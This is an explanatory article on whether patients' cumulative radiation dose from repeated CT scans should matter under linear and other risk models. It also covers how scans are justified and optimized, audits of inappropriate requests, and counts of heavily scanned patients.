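The case against capping patients' doses assumes that an eleventh scan adds the same cancer risk as the first. That follows from the linear model, but some rival models imply otherwise. Earlier doses do increase the risk of skin burns and of side effects from some cancer treatments, so in those cases doctors add up what a patient has already received.

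### Why past dose drops out

Suppose a patient has received a total dose D, and her doctor is considering a scan that would add a dose d. Under the linear model, her added risk of cancer is kD before the scan and k(D + d) after it. The new scan accounts for the difference:

k(D + d) − kD = kd.

When risk rises in a straight line with dose, the past dose D cancels out of the added risk. A 10 mSv scan therefore adds the same 0.05% whether the patient has never had a scan or has already had 500 mSv.

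Sechopoulos makes this argument in words in the panel that Frush and colleagues published. He separates two questions that people often run together. One is whether diagnostic doses cause cancer at all, which he leaves open. The other is whether a dose does more harm to someone who has had earlier doses. He answers no, because the linear model gives every scan the same risk and nobody knows of a mechanism that would make a later one worse. He concludes that if the first CT was worth its risk, the fifth and tenth have the same favourable ratio of benefit to risk, as long as they are still clinically appropriate. (Strictly, the ratio stays the same only if the benefit does.)

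AAPM applies the rule to children too. A child's k is larger than an adult's, so each scan needs a better reason, but the child's past dose is still left out of the calculation.

A patient's age affects the risk of the next scan, but it would matter just as much if she had never had a scan before. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, radiologist Aaron Sodickson and his colleagues wrote in 2009 that the added risk is essentially the same for the first scan and the fiftieth, apart from the patient's age at each.

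### The comparison with sunk costs

Larson, on the same panel as Sechopoulos, thinks people who want doctors to treat patients with a long history of radiation differently are making a mistake similar to the sunk cost fallacy. That fallacy is letting a cost nobody can recover influence a decision, as when someone sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive. Refusing an eleventh scan won't remove whatever risk the first ten created. Health Imaging's *Most radiologists misunderstand prior imaging risks* reports that most radiologists in one survey got this wrong.

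The comparison with sunk costs is a little loose, because people who fall for sunk costs usually continue for too long, while a doctor who worries about past dose may stop too soon. Past spending is also sometimes a good reason to stop. A family that has used up most of its savings should hesitate over another holiday, because spending the next thousand pounds will hurt them more than spending the last thousand did.

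Past dose would matter in the same way if each further millisievert did more harm than the one before. Larson's analogy assumes that it doesn't. The analogy illustrates well what the linear model implies, but it gives no separate reason to believe the model.

### Thirty scans

Although the next scan's risk stays the same, the total keeps growing. In a 2021 article on patients who have many scans, Sodickson takes the case of thirty scans that each add a risk of 0.1%. Simple addition gives 3%. The exact figure is slightly lower, because addition counts twice the few patients whom two different scans would each have harmed. If the scans act independently, the chance that at least one of them causes a cancer is

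1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.0296, or about 2.96%.

The gap of 0.04 percentage points is trivial beside the uncertainty in the 0.1%.

A patient about to have her thirtieth scan therefore has a total risk of about 3%, but her doctor's next decision affects only 0.1 percentage points of it. The total was worth accepting if the benefit of each scan outweighed its 0.1% risk. If none of the scans met that standard, her doctors made thirty small mistakes that together exposed her to a serious risk.

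The same algebra applies to workers. Under ICRP's limits, a welder who has received 100 mSv in the past five years has to stop, while a colleague who has received nothing may carry on. Regulators stop the first welder to limit his total dose, even though the next 10 mSv would add the same risk for either of them.

Regulators and epidemiologists routinely calculate the risk from a total dose built up over many years. The NRC calculates that 1 mSv a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026). The linear formula R = kD gives the same increase of 0.35 percentage points for 70 years at that rate. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist whom Pappas interviewed, estimates that a worker who received the full American limit of 50 mSv every year of a career would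 add 20 percentage points to their lifetime risk of cancer.

So the linear model cannot explain why workers have a cap and patients do not. It only rules out one reason for restricting a heavily scanned patient, that her next scan would be more dangerous than someone else's. The exemption still has to be justified by the benefit patients get from their scans.

### If the line bends

The risk added by a small scan is roughly its dose, d, multiplied by the slope of the risk curve at the patient's past dose, D. Only a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so on any other curve the added risk depends on past dose.

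The best-known alternative is the linear-quadratic model,

R = aD + bD²,

where a and b are constants. One explanation for the squared term is that some harmful changes need two separate breaks in the DNA, close together in space and time. The next scan now adds

a(D + d) + b(D + d)² − aD − bD² = ad + b(2Dd + d²).

The past dose, D, appears in the term 2bDd. As D grows, the next scan gets more dangerous if b is positive and less dangerous if b is negative, because the curve then flattens.

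Suppose a is 5% per sievert and b is 5% per sievert squared. A first scan of 10 mSv then adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk. The same scan adds about 0.06 points after 100 mSv and 0.10 points, twice as much, after 500 mSv. This increase would change few decisions. A scan that cuts the chance of dying by a full percentage point is worth having in all three cases. But if it cut that chance by only 0.08 points, the doctor should approve it after 100 mSv and refuse it after 500 mSv.

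The evidence on the shape of the dose-response curve is mixed. The National Academies' *Health Effects of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiations* (1998) found that the dose response in laboratory studies, from chromosome damage to tumours in animals, is usually nonlinear and often linear-quadratic. It also noted no apparent departure from linearity at doses well below 2 Gy, and called the mismatch between laboratory findings and the risk models a major disagreement.

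Even if the curve does bend, much of a patient's past dose may not affect the risk of the next scan. Cells repair most DNA breaks within hours, so a break from last year's scan is unlikely to remain and combine with one from today's. If so, D in the cross term should include only very recent dose. This may be part of why Vano and colleagues write that ten CTs in a few days carry a different risk from ten over a decade, though the patient also ages over the decade.

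### Thresholds and repair

Some critics of the linear model think small doses do no harm. In their view, whether past doses matter depends on what happens between scans.

Suppose radiation causes no cancer until a person's total dose passes 100 mSv, each further sievert adds a 5% risk of cancer, and the body never repairs the damage. The first ten scans of 10 mSv add no risk, and the eleventh adds 0.05%. The patient's dose record is then essential, because a nearly useless scan does no harm before the total reaches 100 mSv and some harm after.

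If the body repairs all the damage between scans, the doses don't add up. No single scan reaches 100 mSv, so none does any harm, and the patient's past dose is again irrelevant.

Partial repair falls between these cases. If 5% of the remaining damage heals before each new scan, the unrepaired dose immediately after scan n is

10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05 mSv.

The unrepaired dose passes 100 mSv at the fourteenth scan. If half the damage heals between scans, the unrepaired dose never exceeds 20 mSv and the patient can have any number of scans without harm.

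The table compares the risk that the next 10 mSv adds under each assumption. Apart from the linear coefficient, the numbers are illustrative.

| Model | No past dose | After 100 mSv | After 500 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Linear-quadratic, no repair between scans | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 100 mSv threshold, no repair | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 mSv threshold, complete repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

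A much lower threshold would make little difference to the patients in this debate. According to the analysis the NRC cites, any threshold is at most 10 mSv. Without repair, one abdominal CT would reach that threshold, and every later scan would add the same risk as under the linear model.

People who reject linearity therefore can't use it to argue for ignoring past dose. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Counterpoint*, Richard Morin, then chair of the American College of Radiology's safety committee, denied that radiation biology shows CT doses to be "additive in any way". Sechopoulos would also ignore a patient's past dose, but his argument assumes that doses add up linearly. Morin needs a different premise, such as complete repair between scans, and evidence for it.

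AAPM points out that no known biological mechanism makes an earlier exposure increase the cancer risk of a later scan. This gives some support to the view that past dose doesn't make the next exposure more dangerous, but studies that struggle to detect the effect of 10 mSv would struggle even more to detect a change in that effect. The NRC describes cells' response to low doses as complex and probably adaptive. If a first dose prompted cells to repair damage better, the next scan might be safer than it would have been without that dose.

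Another argument relies on uncertainty. Gress, Dickinson and colleagues (2017), in *AAPM medical physics practice guideline 6.a*, call predictions of cancer from imaging doses highly speculative and conclude that doctors should not base decisions on a patient's summed dose. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify ignoring summed dose, because the risk of a single scan is just as speculative and a doctor still has to weigh it before approving the scan.

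### The US review of the linear model

The presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which regulators would treat radiation as safe. The NRC considers such limits appropriate for tissue reactions, because researchers can find the threshold by observation or experiment and regulators can set a limit below it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency also considered such a "go/no-go" system for cancer, but rejected it because current evidence does not support a categorically safe dose.

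The NRC kept the linear model in its July 2026 proposal, although it accepts that biologists have found mechanisms that complicate a straight line, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). The agency also defended the model in 2021, when it denied three petitions that relied on hormesis, the idea that low doses of radiation are good for people. If hormesis were true, a patient's history could matter a great deal, since a scan might help someone with little past exposure and harm someone who had already had the beneficial amount.

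The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* describes a report from Idaho National Laboratory, released about a year before the proposal, that recommended higher dose limits for workers and the public. The NRC left the basic limits alone, but it plans to let workers exceed certain annual limits if their total dose stays within a limit covering several years. The agency would still add up workers' doses, but over a longer period.

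The public comment period closed on August 31, 2026. The NRC must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. McDermott reported that in July the agency expected to finish within months.

The patient exemption does not depend on the outcome of the dispute over dose limits, because those limits are for workers and the public. But a safe threshold for lifetime dose would have weakened the case for ignoring patients' past doses, because doctors would have wanted to know how close each patient was to it.

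### What earlier scans change

Earlier scans also produced images, and those can change the benefit of the next one. Suppose a woman has recurring abdominal pain. Her doctor thinks there is a 2% chance that a CT will find something treatable, and that treatment would then cut her chance of dying by five percentage points. The expected benefit is

0.02 × 5% = 0.1%,

which is twice the 0.05% risk from a 10 mSv scan. After several scans have found nothing, the doctor may put the chance of a useful finding at 0.5%. The benefit of another scan is then 0.025%, half the risk, and the doctor should refuse it.

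The patient's history changed the decision, but the dose was irrelevant. Another patient might have the same cumulative dose from scans after a car crash. Doctors might learn very little from those scans about a new pain in his abdomen, so his next scan could still be worthwhile. A doctor could tell the two patients apart from a list of their scans and results, but not from their totals in millisieverts, so Larson would rather spend money on giving doctors access to earlier images than on adding up doses.

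In a statement that Imaging Technology News reported, Sodickson said that decisions about CT should balance its expected benefits against "the potential cumulative risks of recurrent imaging". This is consistent with his remark about the fiftieth scan if the cumulative risk is a reason to look harder at the benefit. According to AuntMinnie, he and his colleagues were particularly suspicious of follow-up scans that kept coming back negative, and singled out patients who had never had cancer or whose cancer had responded to treatment. Such a patient may have a high total risk and little to gain from another scan, so her doctor should ask for a stronger reason before ordering one. That advice is sensible, provided that the doctor refuses the scan because its benefit is low.

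### Planning a series in advance

When doctors can foresee a whole series of scans, they can still change the total dose because none of it has been given yet. Suppose a patient who has finished cancer treatment is due a 10 mSv CT every six months for five years. The ten scans would add a risk of about 0.5%, while one scan a year would add about 0.25%. The doctors have to decide whether finding a relapse up to six months sooner is worth the extra 0.25%.

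Approving each scan separately can miss the better plan. Switching to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses no ionizing radiation, may require a new baseline scan and some delay. That might not be worth the trouble to avoid a single risk of 0.05%, but it could be worth it to avoid ten. In general, if switching has a one-off cost F in the same unit as risk, and the two types of scan are equally useful, it pays when

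n × kd > F,

where n is the number of scans still to come. Past dose doesn't appear here either. If the doctors think of the switch after six scans, only the remaining four count.

In a 2021 joint statement, the IAEA and other organizations called for imaging strategies for conditions that are likely to need many scans, including what type of scan to use and how often. As Frush and colleagues report, the organizations also asked that doctors have the patient's earlier clinical and dose information when they can foresee a series of scans. The planning advice follows from the linear model, but the request for past doses does not, and specialists still disagree about that request.

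### Skin dose

Fluoroscopy is live X-ray video. A cardiologist may use it to steer a thin tube through a patient's arteries, and in a difficult procedure the beam can stay on one patch of skin for a long time. A dose of about 2 Gy (2,000 mGy) can redden the skin temporarily, and much higher doses can leave wounds that need surgery.

For skin injury, past dose does make the next exposure more dangerous. AAPM explains that radiation damages the outer layers of the skin, which normally protect the tissue underneath. If a second exposure comes before those layers have recovered, it can injure the deeper tissue. Suppose a patient receives 1.5 Gy to one patch of his back today and another 1.5 Gy to the same patch next week. Neither dose alone would normally cause a burn, but together they may. If the second beam entered through his side, the doses would not combine.

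AAPM therefore considers it reasonable to look back over the two to three months before a fluoroscopic procedure. Gress and colleagues reject summed dose as a guide to cancer risk but say its most appropriate use is for skin injury. The British Institute of Radiology's *BIR and UKHSA publish joint statement on radiation dose* (2023) makes a similar exception for several high-dose procedures on the same area within a short time. The exception also covers CT perfusion, which scans one region repeatedly to track blood flow.

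On the panel that Frush and colleagues published, Jenia Vassileva of the IAEA explains that doctors can use the record to postpone the next procedure, change how they carry it out, and check the patient's skin afterwards. The record has to show how much radiation each area of skin received. Gress and colleagues warn that the figures the machine reports do not accurately reflect the dose the patient absorbed, and that adding up figures from different parts of the body may produce a meaningless total.

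Hospitals use dose thresholds to decide which patients to follow up. In 2010 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a US advisory body, suggested following up patients whose most exposed patch of skin had received 3 Gy. Because staff can rarely measure skin dose directly, it also suggested a threshold of 5 Gy for the dose that the machine calculates at a fixed reference point. Doctors don't have to stop a procedure at either threshold, because abandoning it halfway may be worse for the patient than a burn.

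The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, used to set a much higher trigger, a cumulative dose above 15 Gy to a single field. It classed such a dose as a sentinel event, a serious incident that a hospital is expected to investigate, and suggested adding up doses over six months to a year. It has since dropped the dose threshold, and fluoroscopy now counts as a sentinel event if it causes permanent tissue injury and the staff had failed to optimize the procedure or follow recognized practice.

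### Repeat radiotherapy

Radiotherapy raises the same problem at far higher doses. The beam that kills a tumour also irradiates healthy organs nearby, and a patient whose cancer returns may need treatment in the same place.

The spinal cord is a well-studied example. QUANTEC, a 2010 review of clinical data, estimated that for patients treated in daily sessions of 2 Gy, the risk of serious damage to the cord is about 0.2% after a total of 50 Gy, 6% after 60 Gy and 50% after 69 Gy. Going from 50 to 60 Gy adds about six percentage points of risk and the next 9 Gy adds about 44, so a doctor who ignored the earlier dose could paralyse the patient.

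The spinal cord also partly recovers, so old dose counts for less than new dose. QUANTEC found evidence of at least 25% recovery six months after the first course. If a patient has had 40 Gy to the cord and the doctors assume that a quarter of the damage has healed, they count the 40 Gy as 30 Gy and can give another 20 Gy before reaching a limit of 50 Gy. They must also correct for the size of each session, because a few large doses harm the cord more than many small ones with the same total. They may still decide to exceed 50 Gy if the tumour is about to paralyse the patient.

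### A lifetime limit on a cancer drug

Doctors also set lifetime limits outside radiology. Anthracyclines are chemotherapy drugs that can permanently damage the heart. Doctors measure doses of doxorubicin, a common anthracycline, in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²) and add them up over the patient's life. Many stop at a total of 450 to 550 mg/m², or earlier if the patient has had chest radiotherapy.

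Swain, Whaley and Ewer estimated in 2003 that about 5% of patients would have heart failure by a cumulative dose of 400 mg/m², 26% by 550 and 48% by 700. Each 50 mg/m² adds an average of about 0.6 percentage points of risk over the first 400 mg/m², and about seven between 400 and 550 mg/m². The same dose is roughly 11 times as dangerous in the later range because of what the patient has already received.

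AAPM argues that patients should have no exposure limits in imaging and says the same rationale applies to drugs and surgery. Doxorubicin is a clear exception. As with a CT scan, the patient gets both the benefit and the risk, but doctors still track the patient's lifetime dose. A cumulative limit can therefore still be useful when the patient benefits from the treatment. Its usefulness also depends on how the risk of the next dose changes as the total grows.

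A doctor who could accurately estimate the risk of each doxorubicin dose from the patient's total so far would still not need a fixed limit. She could stop when the risk of the next dose exceeded its benefit. The usual limit is a convenient approximation of that stopping point, and doctors sometimes exceed it, for example with dexrazoxane, a drug that helps protect the heart. Under the linear model, CT has no such stopping point, because past scans don't increase the risk of the next one.

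## How each scan is approved and its dose kept down

Under the linear model, there is no total dose at which a doctor should stop scanning. A patient therefore depends on someone to refuse scans he doesn't need and to set the scanner properly for the ones he does. Suppose a 45-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with sudden, severe pain in his side. The doctor suspects a kidney stone and requests a CT of the abdomen and pelvis.

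### Who decides that a scan is worthwhile

ICRP divides justification in medicine into three levels. The most general is whether medicine should use radiation at all, and ICRP takes as given that it should. The next is whether a particular procedure suits a particular purpose, such as CT for suspected kidney stones. Professional bodies usually decide this with health authorities and regulators, and they should reconsider it when the evidence or the technology changes. The last is whether the scan will do this man more good than harm.

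Two doctors normally share that last decision. The referrer examines the patient and writes the request. The practitioner, usually a radiologist, knows what each type of scan can show and takes clinical responsibility for approving the request. European law requires this approval before the scan, according to the European Commission's *European co-ordinated action on improving justification of computed tomography* (2024). Sometimes one doctor fills both roles, so nobody else checks the request.

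The International Basic Safety Standards, as Frush and colleagues quote them, require the doctors to consider whether the request is appropriate, how urgent it is, the characteristics of the exposure and of the patient, and relevant information from the patient's earlier procedures. Children and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding need particular care. The standards also forbid hospitals to scan anyone without a request that gives the clinical context, unless the scan is part of an approved screening programme.

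The IAEA's *Justification and optimization* turns this into five questions for the referrer. Has the patient already had the scan? Does he need it? Does he need it now? Is it the best test for the clinical question? Has the referrer explained the problem to the radiologist? If the man with the pain had a CT last month that showed a small stone, an ultrasound may be enough today.

No doctor remembers the evidence for every combination of symptom and scan, so professional societies publish referral guidelines. The European Society of Radiology's version, ESR iGuide, adapts criteria from the American College of Radiology. The guide covers more than 2,300 clinical scenarios and scores each possible test from 1 to 9, according to *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe* (Singer, Saban and colleagues, 2024). A score of 7 or more means fully appropriate, 4 to 6 partially appropriate,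 and 3 or less inappropriate.

When a doctor enters the symptoms and the scan she wants on the ordering screen, decision-support software displays the scan's score and any better alternatives. She can usually order the original scan anyway.

Many hospitals do not fully follow this procedure. Foley et al. (2022) surveyed regulators and radiology societies in 30 European countries, and only 24 of the 51 respondents said that a medical practitioner justifies each CT in advance. In the European Commission's project, 50 of 70 imaging centres said they fully evaluated requests before scanning, and 45 said they rejected inappropriate ones. Guidelines were at least partly available in 45 centres, but only 13 of those reported evidence that referrers routinely used them. The centres were describing their own conduct, so these figures may well overstate how closely they follow the procedure.

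### Setting the scanner

After approving the request, the radiologist chooses a protocol, which sets the scanner's settings, the length of body to scan and the number of passes. Some liver examinations need several passes as an injected dye moves through the organ, but a kidney stone shows up on a single pass without dye. Each extra pass over the same region adds about as much radiation as the first, so a three-pass protocol would roughly triple the man's dose, and his doctors would learn little more about the stone.

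Too little radiation makes the image grainy. Radiologists call the graininess noise, and it varies roughly as

noise ∝ 1 / √dose.

Halving the dose therefore raises the noise by about 41%, and cutting it to a quarter doubles the noise. How much noise is tolerable depends on what the doctor is looking for. A stone is much denser than the tissue around it and stands out even in a noisy image, while a small liver tumour may differ so little from healthy liver that the noise hides it. The man with the suspected stone might need only 3 mSv, compared with 11 mSv for a typical CT of the same region.

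The dose needed also depends on the patient's size. Roughly every four centimetres of soft tissue absorbs half of the radiation that reaches it, so a patient eight centimetres thicker needs about four times the scanner output for the same image noise. Modern scanners adjust their output to the patient automatically. Adult settings would give a small child far more radiation than the image requires.

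The need for a readable image sets a floor under the dose. Suppose a department cuts its abdominal protocol from 11 to 9 mSv, and a fraction p of the new scans turn out too noisy and have to be repeated at 11 mSv. The average dose per patient becomes

9 + 11p mSv,

which is lower than before only if p is less than 2/11, or about 18%. A repeat scan is also the milder kind of failure. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour in a noisy image, nobody orders the repeat.

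### How a survey of doses becomes a benchmark

A department cannot tell from its own records whether it uses more radiation than it should, so it compares its doses with diagnostic reference levels. To set a level, a regulator or professional body asks departments for their typical dose in one type of examination, usually the median for patients of ordinary size. The level is normally the 75th percentile of these doses, the value that separates the highest quarter from the rest. For CT, the survey uses the dose figures that the scanner reports.

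Suppose eight departments report medians of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20 mGy. The benchmark is the 75th percentile, which falls halfway between the sixth and seventh values, at 13.5 mGy. The departments at 15 and 20 mGy should find out why their doses are higher. One may treat unusually heavy patients, and the other may never have changed the settings that came with the machine. If both come down to 12 mGy and the others stay the same, the benchmark in the next survey will be 12 mGy, so repeated surveys can gradually lower doses across departments.

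The reference level compares departments only with one another. If all eight used twice the radiation they needed, the level would be twice as high as it should be and six of them would still pass. Surveys therefore often publish the median too (9.5 mGy here), as an "achievable dose" that a department with good equipment and sound protocols should be able to reach. A department well below the reference level may be producing images too poor to read. An individual heavy patient's dose may exceed the level for good reason.

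### How many poor requests get through

According to the European Commission, earlier studies put the share of unjustified CT scans at 20% to 40%, and above 70% for some procedures. Countries were hard to compare because the studies used different methods, so the Commission funded EU-JUST-CT, a project that used a single method to audit CT requests in Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary and Slovenia.

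Singer and colleagues report that the project collected 6,734 requests for scans that 125 centres carried out over one or two working days in 2022. Two radiologists from other regions of the same country scored each request against iGuide, and one of the project's leaders settled disagreements. Of the 5,899 requests they could score, 75% were fully appropriate and about 8% inappropriate, with the rest in between. The fully appropriate share ranged from 58% in Greece to 86% in Denmark.

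Roughly another 9.5% of the requests contained too little clinical information to score. The project treated these as unjustified, since a radiologist can't weigh a benefit that nobody has described. Counting them lowers the fully appropriate share from 75% to about 68%. (In Slovenia, some of the unscored requests may simply have concerned conditions that iGuide didn't cover.)

Two other audits had similar results. Brkljačić, Karoussou-Schreiner and colleagues (2024), in *Workshop Proceedings*, describe a Swedish audit that used only software to score adult CT and MRI requests from October 2021. *Machine learning and deep learning for classifying the justification of brain CT* reports an audit of 2,958 brain CT requests from three sites. Common poor reasons for scanning included dizziness and long-lasting headaches with no new features.

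| Audit | Who scored the requests | Appropriate | In between | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT in seven EU countries | Two radiologists each | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| CT and MRI in Sweden | Software | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Brain CT at three sites | Two radiographers, then radiologists if they disagreed | 65% | 27% | 8% |

Patients referred for an inappropriate CT usually do need imaging, but of a different kind. In Luxembourg's national audit, every inappropriate CT request had a suitable substitute. In the seven-country audit, the better choice was often MRI, which could have given an equally good or better answer without the radiation.

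The scores are less reliable than they look. In the brain CT audit, the two radiographers disagreed on 32% of requests. Their kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the seven-country audit, one radiologist judged a request appropriate and the other inappropriate in 3% of cases in Estonia and Finland and 14% in Greece. Some referrers may also have explained their reasons by telephone, in which case the written requests would make their decisions look worse than they were.

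The seven-country audit also left out rejected requests, so it cannot show how many poor requests radiologists stopped or how many good ones they wrongly refused. It left out patients' earlier imaging too, so the auditors judged each scan as if it were the first and could give a needless repeat of the previous day's scan the top score. The 75% figure may therefore be too high for patients who have many scans.

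Approval can improve, as it did in Luxembourg, which has one of the highest CT rates in Europe. The appropriate share of CT requests there rose from 61% in 2016 to 75% in 2023. Brkljačić and colleagues report that the country had introduced a referral form with compulsory fields for clinical information, required six hours of training for referrers and practitioners, and advertised on buses. The auditors discussed their disagreements in 2016 but not in 2023, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. However, the appropriate share of MRI requests hardly changed (78% to 80%) under the same change of method, which suggests that much of the improvement in CT was real.

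### Trials of decision-support software

Doctors' habits at one Irish hospital changed little while its guidelines were a separate document. Brkljačić and colleagues report that when the hospital built the guidelines into its ordering software, the number of CT scans fell, mainly because doctors ordered fewer duplicates. A cyber-attack then disabled the software for a few months, and the old habits returned. This is fairly good evidence that the software caused the drop.

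Most other encouraging results are weaker. *Impact and effect of imaging referral guidelines on patients and radiology services*, a systematic review, found nine studies that measured how appropriate referrals were, and all nine reported improvement after hospitals introduced guidelines, software or similar measures. But referrals could have improved over the same period for other reasons.

*CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders*, by Morton, describes a German trial that compared 13 university hospital departments given decision-support software with 13 that went without. Inappropriate requests fell from 7.6% to 6.4% in the departments with the software and from 6.3% to 5.2% in the others. The researchers found no significant effect, though a simple before-and-after comparison of the first group would have suggested that the software worked.

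Doctors in the trial rarely changed a request after the software marked it inappropriate. They complained that the software was slow and lacked the clinical indications they needed, and every department stopped using it after the trial. The researchers point out that these hospitals made few inappropriate requests to begin with, so the software had little to correct. It might do better in hospitals where a third of requests are inappropriate.

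Other trials found modest benefits. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* (Carriero, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that gave groups of clinicians the software at different times, in random order. The share of appropriate CT and MRI orders rose from 77.0% to 80.1%, but doctors ordered about as many scans as before. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomized 3,511 clinicians at an American hospital group and found significantly fewer of the orders that the software was designed to flag. Neither result proves that patients were better off, since a doctor can raise a score without choosing a better test, just by describing the same patient in more favourable terms.

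The United States tried to make such software compulsory for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. A 2014 law required doctors to consult approved software before ordering CT, MRI or nuclear medicine scans. Doctors whose orders departed furthest from the guidelines would eventually have needed advance permission for their scans. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began with a voluntary period in July 2018 and a testing period in 2020, then repeatedly postponed the penalties, according to its *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. It paused the programme and rescinded the rules from January 1, 2024, and has set no date for restarting.

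AHRA's *CMS proposal rescinds appropriate use criteria AUC regulations* explains that the requirement to report each consultation on the insurance claim in real time was a major obstacle. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, also notes that Medicare expected to save $700 million a year from fewer unnecessary scans. Because the penalties never took effect, the programme's collapse is evidence of a problem with the paperwork. It is still unclear whether compulsory checks would have improved doctors' requests.

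### Falling doses and differences between hospitals

Optimization has a better record. In August 2026, UW Medicine's *CT scan radiation doses fell substantially in past decade* reported a study led by Kalpana Kanal, a medical physicist at the University of Washington. Her team compared more than 5.2 million adult scans from 592 American facilities in 2025 with a smaller set from 2014. Across the ten most common types of examination, the scanners' dose output had fallen by 21.8% and the achievable dose by 9.3%. If the first figure is an average over all scans, the gap between the two would be consistent with the highest-dose departments having cut their doses the most.

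Kanal credits better scanners, better training, settings that fit the patient's size, and accreditation programmes that check hospitals' practice. The study compares two dates, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. If the number of scans rose by 28%, a 21.8% fall in dose per scan would leave the population's total dose unchanged.

Large differences between hospitals suggest that many can lower their doses. In 2019 Smith-Bindman and colleagues compared two million adult CT scans from 151 institutions in seven countries. After adjustment for differences between patients, the average effective dose of an abdominal CT still ranged from about 7 mSv in one country to about 26 mSv in another. The make of scanner explained little of this variation. Most of it came from how staff used the scanners, so hospitals could close much of the gap by changing their protocols.

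In 2023, Medicare adopted a quality measure that gives the percentage of a hospital's adult CT scans in which the dose was too high for the type of examination and the patient's size, or the image was too noisy. Without the noise criterion, a hospital could improve its score by lowering doses until its images were unreadable. Hospitals could choose to report the measure from 2025.

### Why poor requests still win approval

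A referrer often can't answer the IAEA's question about whether the patient has already had the scan. Brkljačić and colleagues list poor access to earlier images and records as one of the barriers in Luxembourg. Estonia has a national image archive, so a doctor there can look up a scan from another hospital. According to the European Commission's project, direct access to earlier images and records is essential for proper justification. The drop in duplicate scans at the Irish hospital suggests that a well-timed prompt can also help.

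Radiologists often don't know why the referrer wants the scan. In a review of emergency CT requests, 97% gave the doctor's initial impression but only 29% stated the question the scan was supposed to answer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Asking a colleague to justify a request may take longer than doing the scan, and radiologists may not have the time. Carriero and colleagues report that at one institution, the number of CT and MRI images per radiologist per minute of working time rose from 2.9 in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010.

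Fear of litigation gives doctors a reason to order scans that are unlikely to change treatment. *Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department* names this as one cause of the growth in CT. The department's radiologists received 2.4 times as many head CT requests in 2023 as in 2008. Carriero and colleagues report that 25% of the requests the auditors could assess were usually not appropriate.

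It is less clear how strongly the fear of being sued affects any one decision. *Effect of clinical decision rules, patient cost and malpractice information* reports an experiment in which 167 clinicians considered an imaginary patient with a mild head injury. About two-thirds ordered a CT at first, and 46% did after reading a decision rule for such injuries. Some then read about court judgements against doctors who had not ordered a scan, and 49% of that group ordered one, which was not a significant change. But the clinicians could not be sued over an imaginary patient, so the experiment probably understates the pressure on a real ward.

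Payment per scan adds to this pressure. In Belgium the hospital or doctor receives a fee for each examination, and the European Commission accepts that this may make extra scans profitable. Private centres often did worse than public ones in the audits. In Greece, 50% of private centres' scored requests were fully appropriate, compared with 72% in public centres. Belgium's private hospitals also trailed its public ones, with 70% against 79%, even though both work under the same payment rules, so the profit motive may not fully explain the gap. Different patients and referrers may explain part of it. Belgian family doctors' requests, for instance, were fully appropriate only 53% of the time, compared with 80% for specialists' requests.

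The most serious weakness for patients who have many scans is that nobody has to oversee the whole series. An emergency doctor, a surgeon and a cancer specialist may each request a reasonable scan in the same month, and three different radiologists may approve them, without anyone having to ask whether one well-chosen scan could have replaced all three. Frush and colleagues describe accountability for recurrent imaging as unclear. Reference levels don't solve this, because each applies to only one type of examination.

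The IAEA's *Bonn Call for Action*, which came out of a 2012 conference, set out ten actions for the following decade. According to ESTRO's *Report from IAEA Radiation Protection in Medicine*, more than 650 people from over 120 countries met in Vienna in December 2025, concluded that those actions were still valid, and endorsed an update called Bonn+. The IAEA and its partners still had to write the update and expected to finish between December 2026 and mid-2027.

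Participants expected Bonn+ to call for protection that fits the individual patient, fuller use of ethical principles, and better communication with patients about benefits and risks. They also wanted it to cover the safe use of AI and ways to keep enough trained staff. More staff would give radiologists time to question requests. None of these items makes anyone responsible for a patient's whole series of scans, although fitting protection to the individual could lead to that.

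## How much dose patients accumulate and what is known of the harm

*Radiation risk issues in recurrent imaging* (Brower and Rehani, 2021) explains that hospitals had no routine way to track the doses patients accumulated from repeated scans until electronic records, standard dose reports and new software arrived in the 2000s. Researchers have since used those records to count how many patients reach a cumulative effective dose of 100 mSv.

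Researchers chose 100 mSv because many of a patient's organs will by then have received more than 100 mGy, a dose at which expert bodies are confident that radiation causes cancer. Under the linear model, 100 mSv corresponds to an added cancer risk of about 0.5%, but nothing changes suddenly at that level.

### How many patients reach 100 mSv

The best-known count, published in 2020, covered 2.5 million patients who had CT scans at 324 hospitals, most of them American. *Radiation protection perspective to recurrent medical imaging* (Vassileva and Holmberg, 2021) reports that 1.33% of them, about 33,000 people, reached a cumulative dose of 100 mSv. Within that group, the median dose was 130 mSv and the highest was 1,185 mSv.

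The hospitals belonged to four groups whose records covered different lengths of time. In the group with 13 months of records, 0.64% of patients reached 100 mSv. In the two groups with five years of records, 1.5% and 3.4% did.

The percentage of patients who reach 100 mSv means little without the period it covers, because a patient's total can only grow. In a French national sample of 319,187 patients, 0.49% reached 100 mSv within one year, 1.44% within three years and 2.25% within six. About a quarter of the high-dose patients were under 55. In Sodickson's 2009 study, which looked back over 22 years at one American academic centre, 15% of patients had reached 100 mSv.

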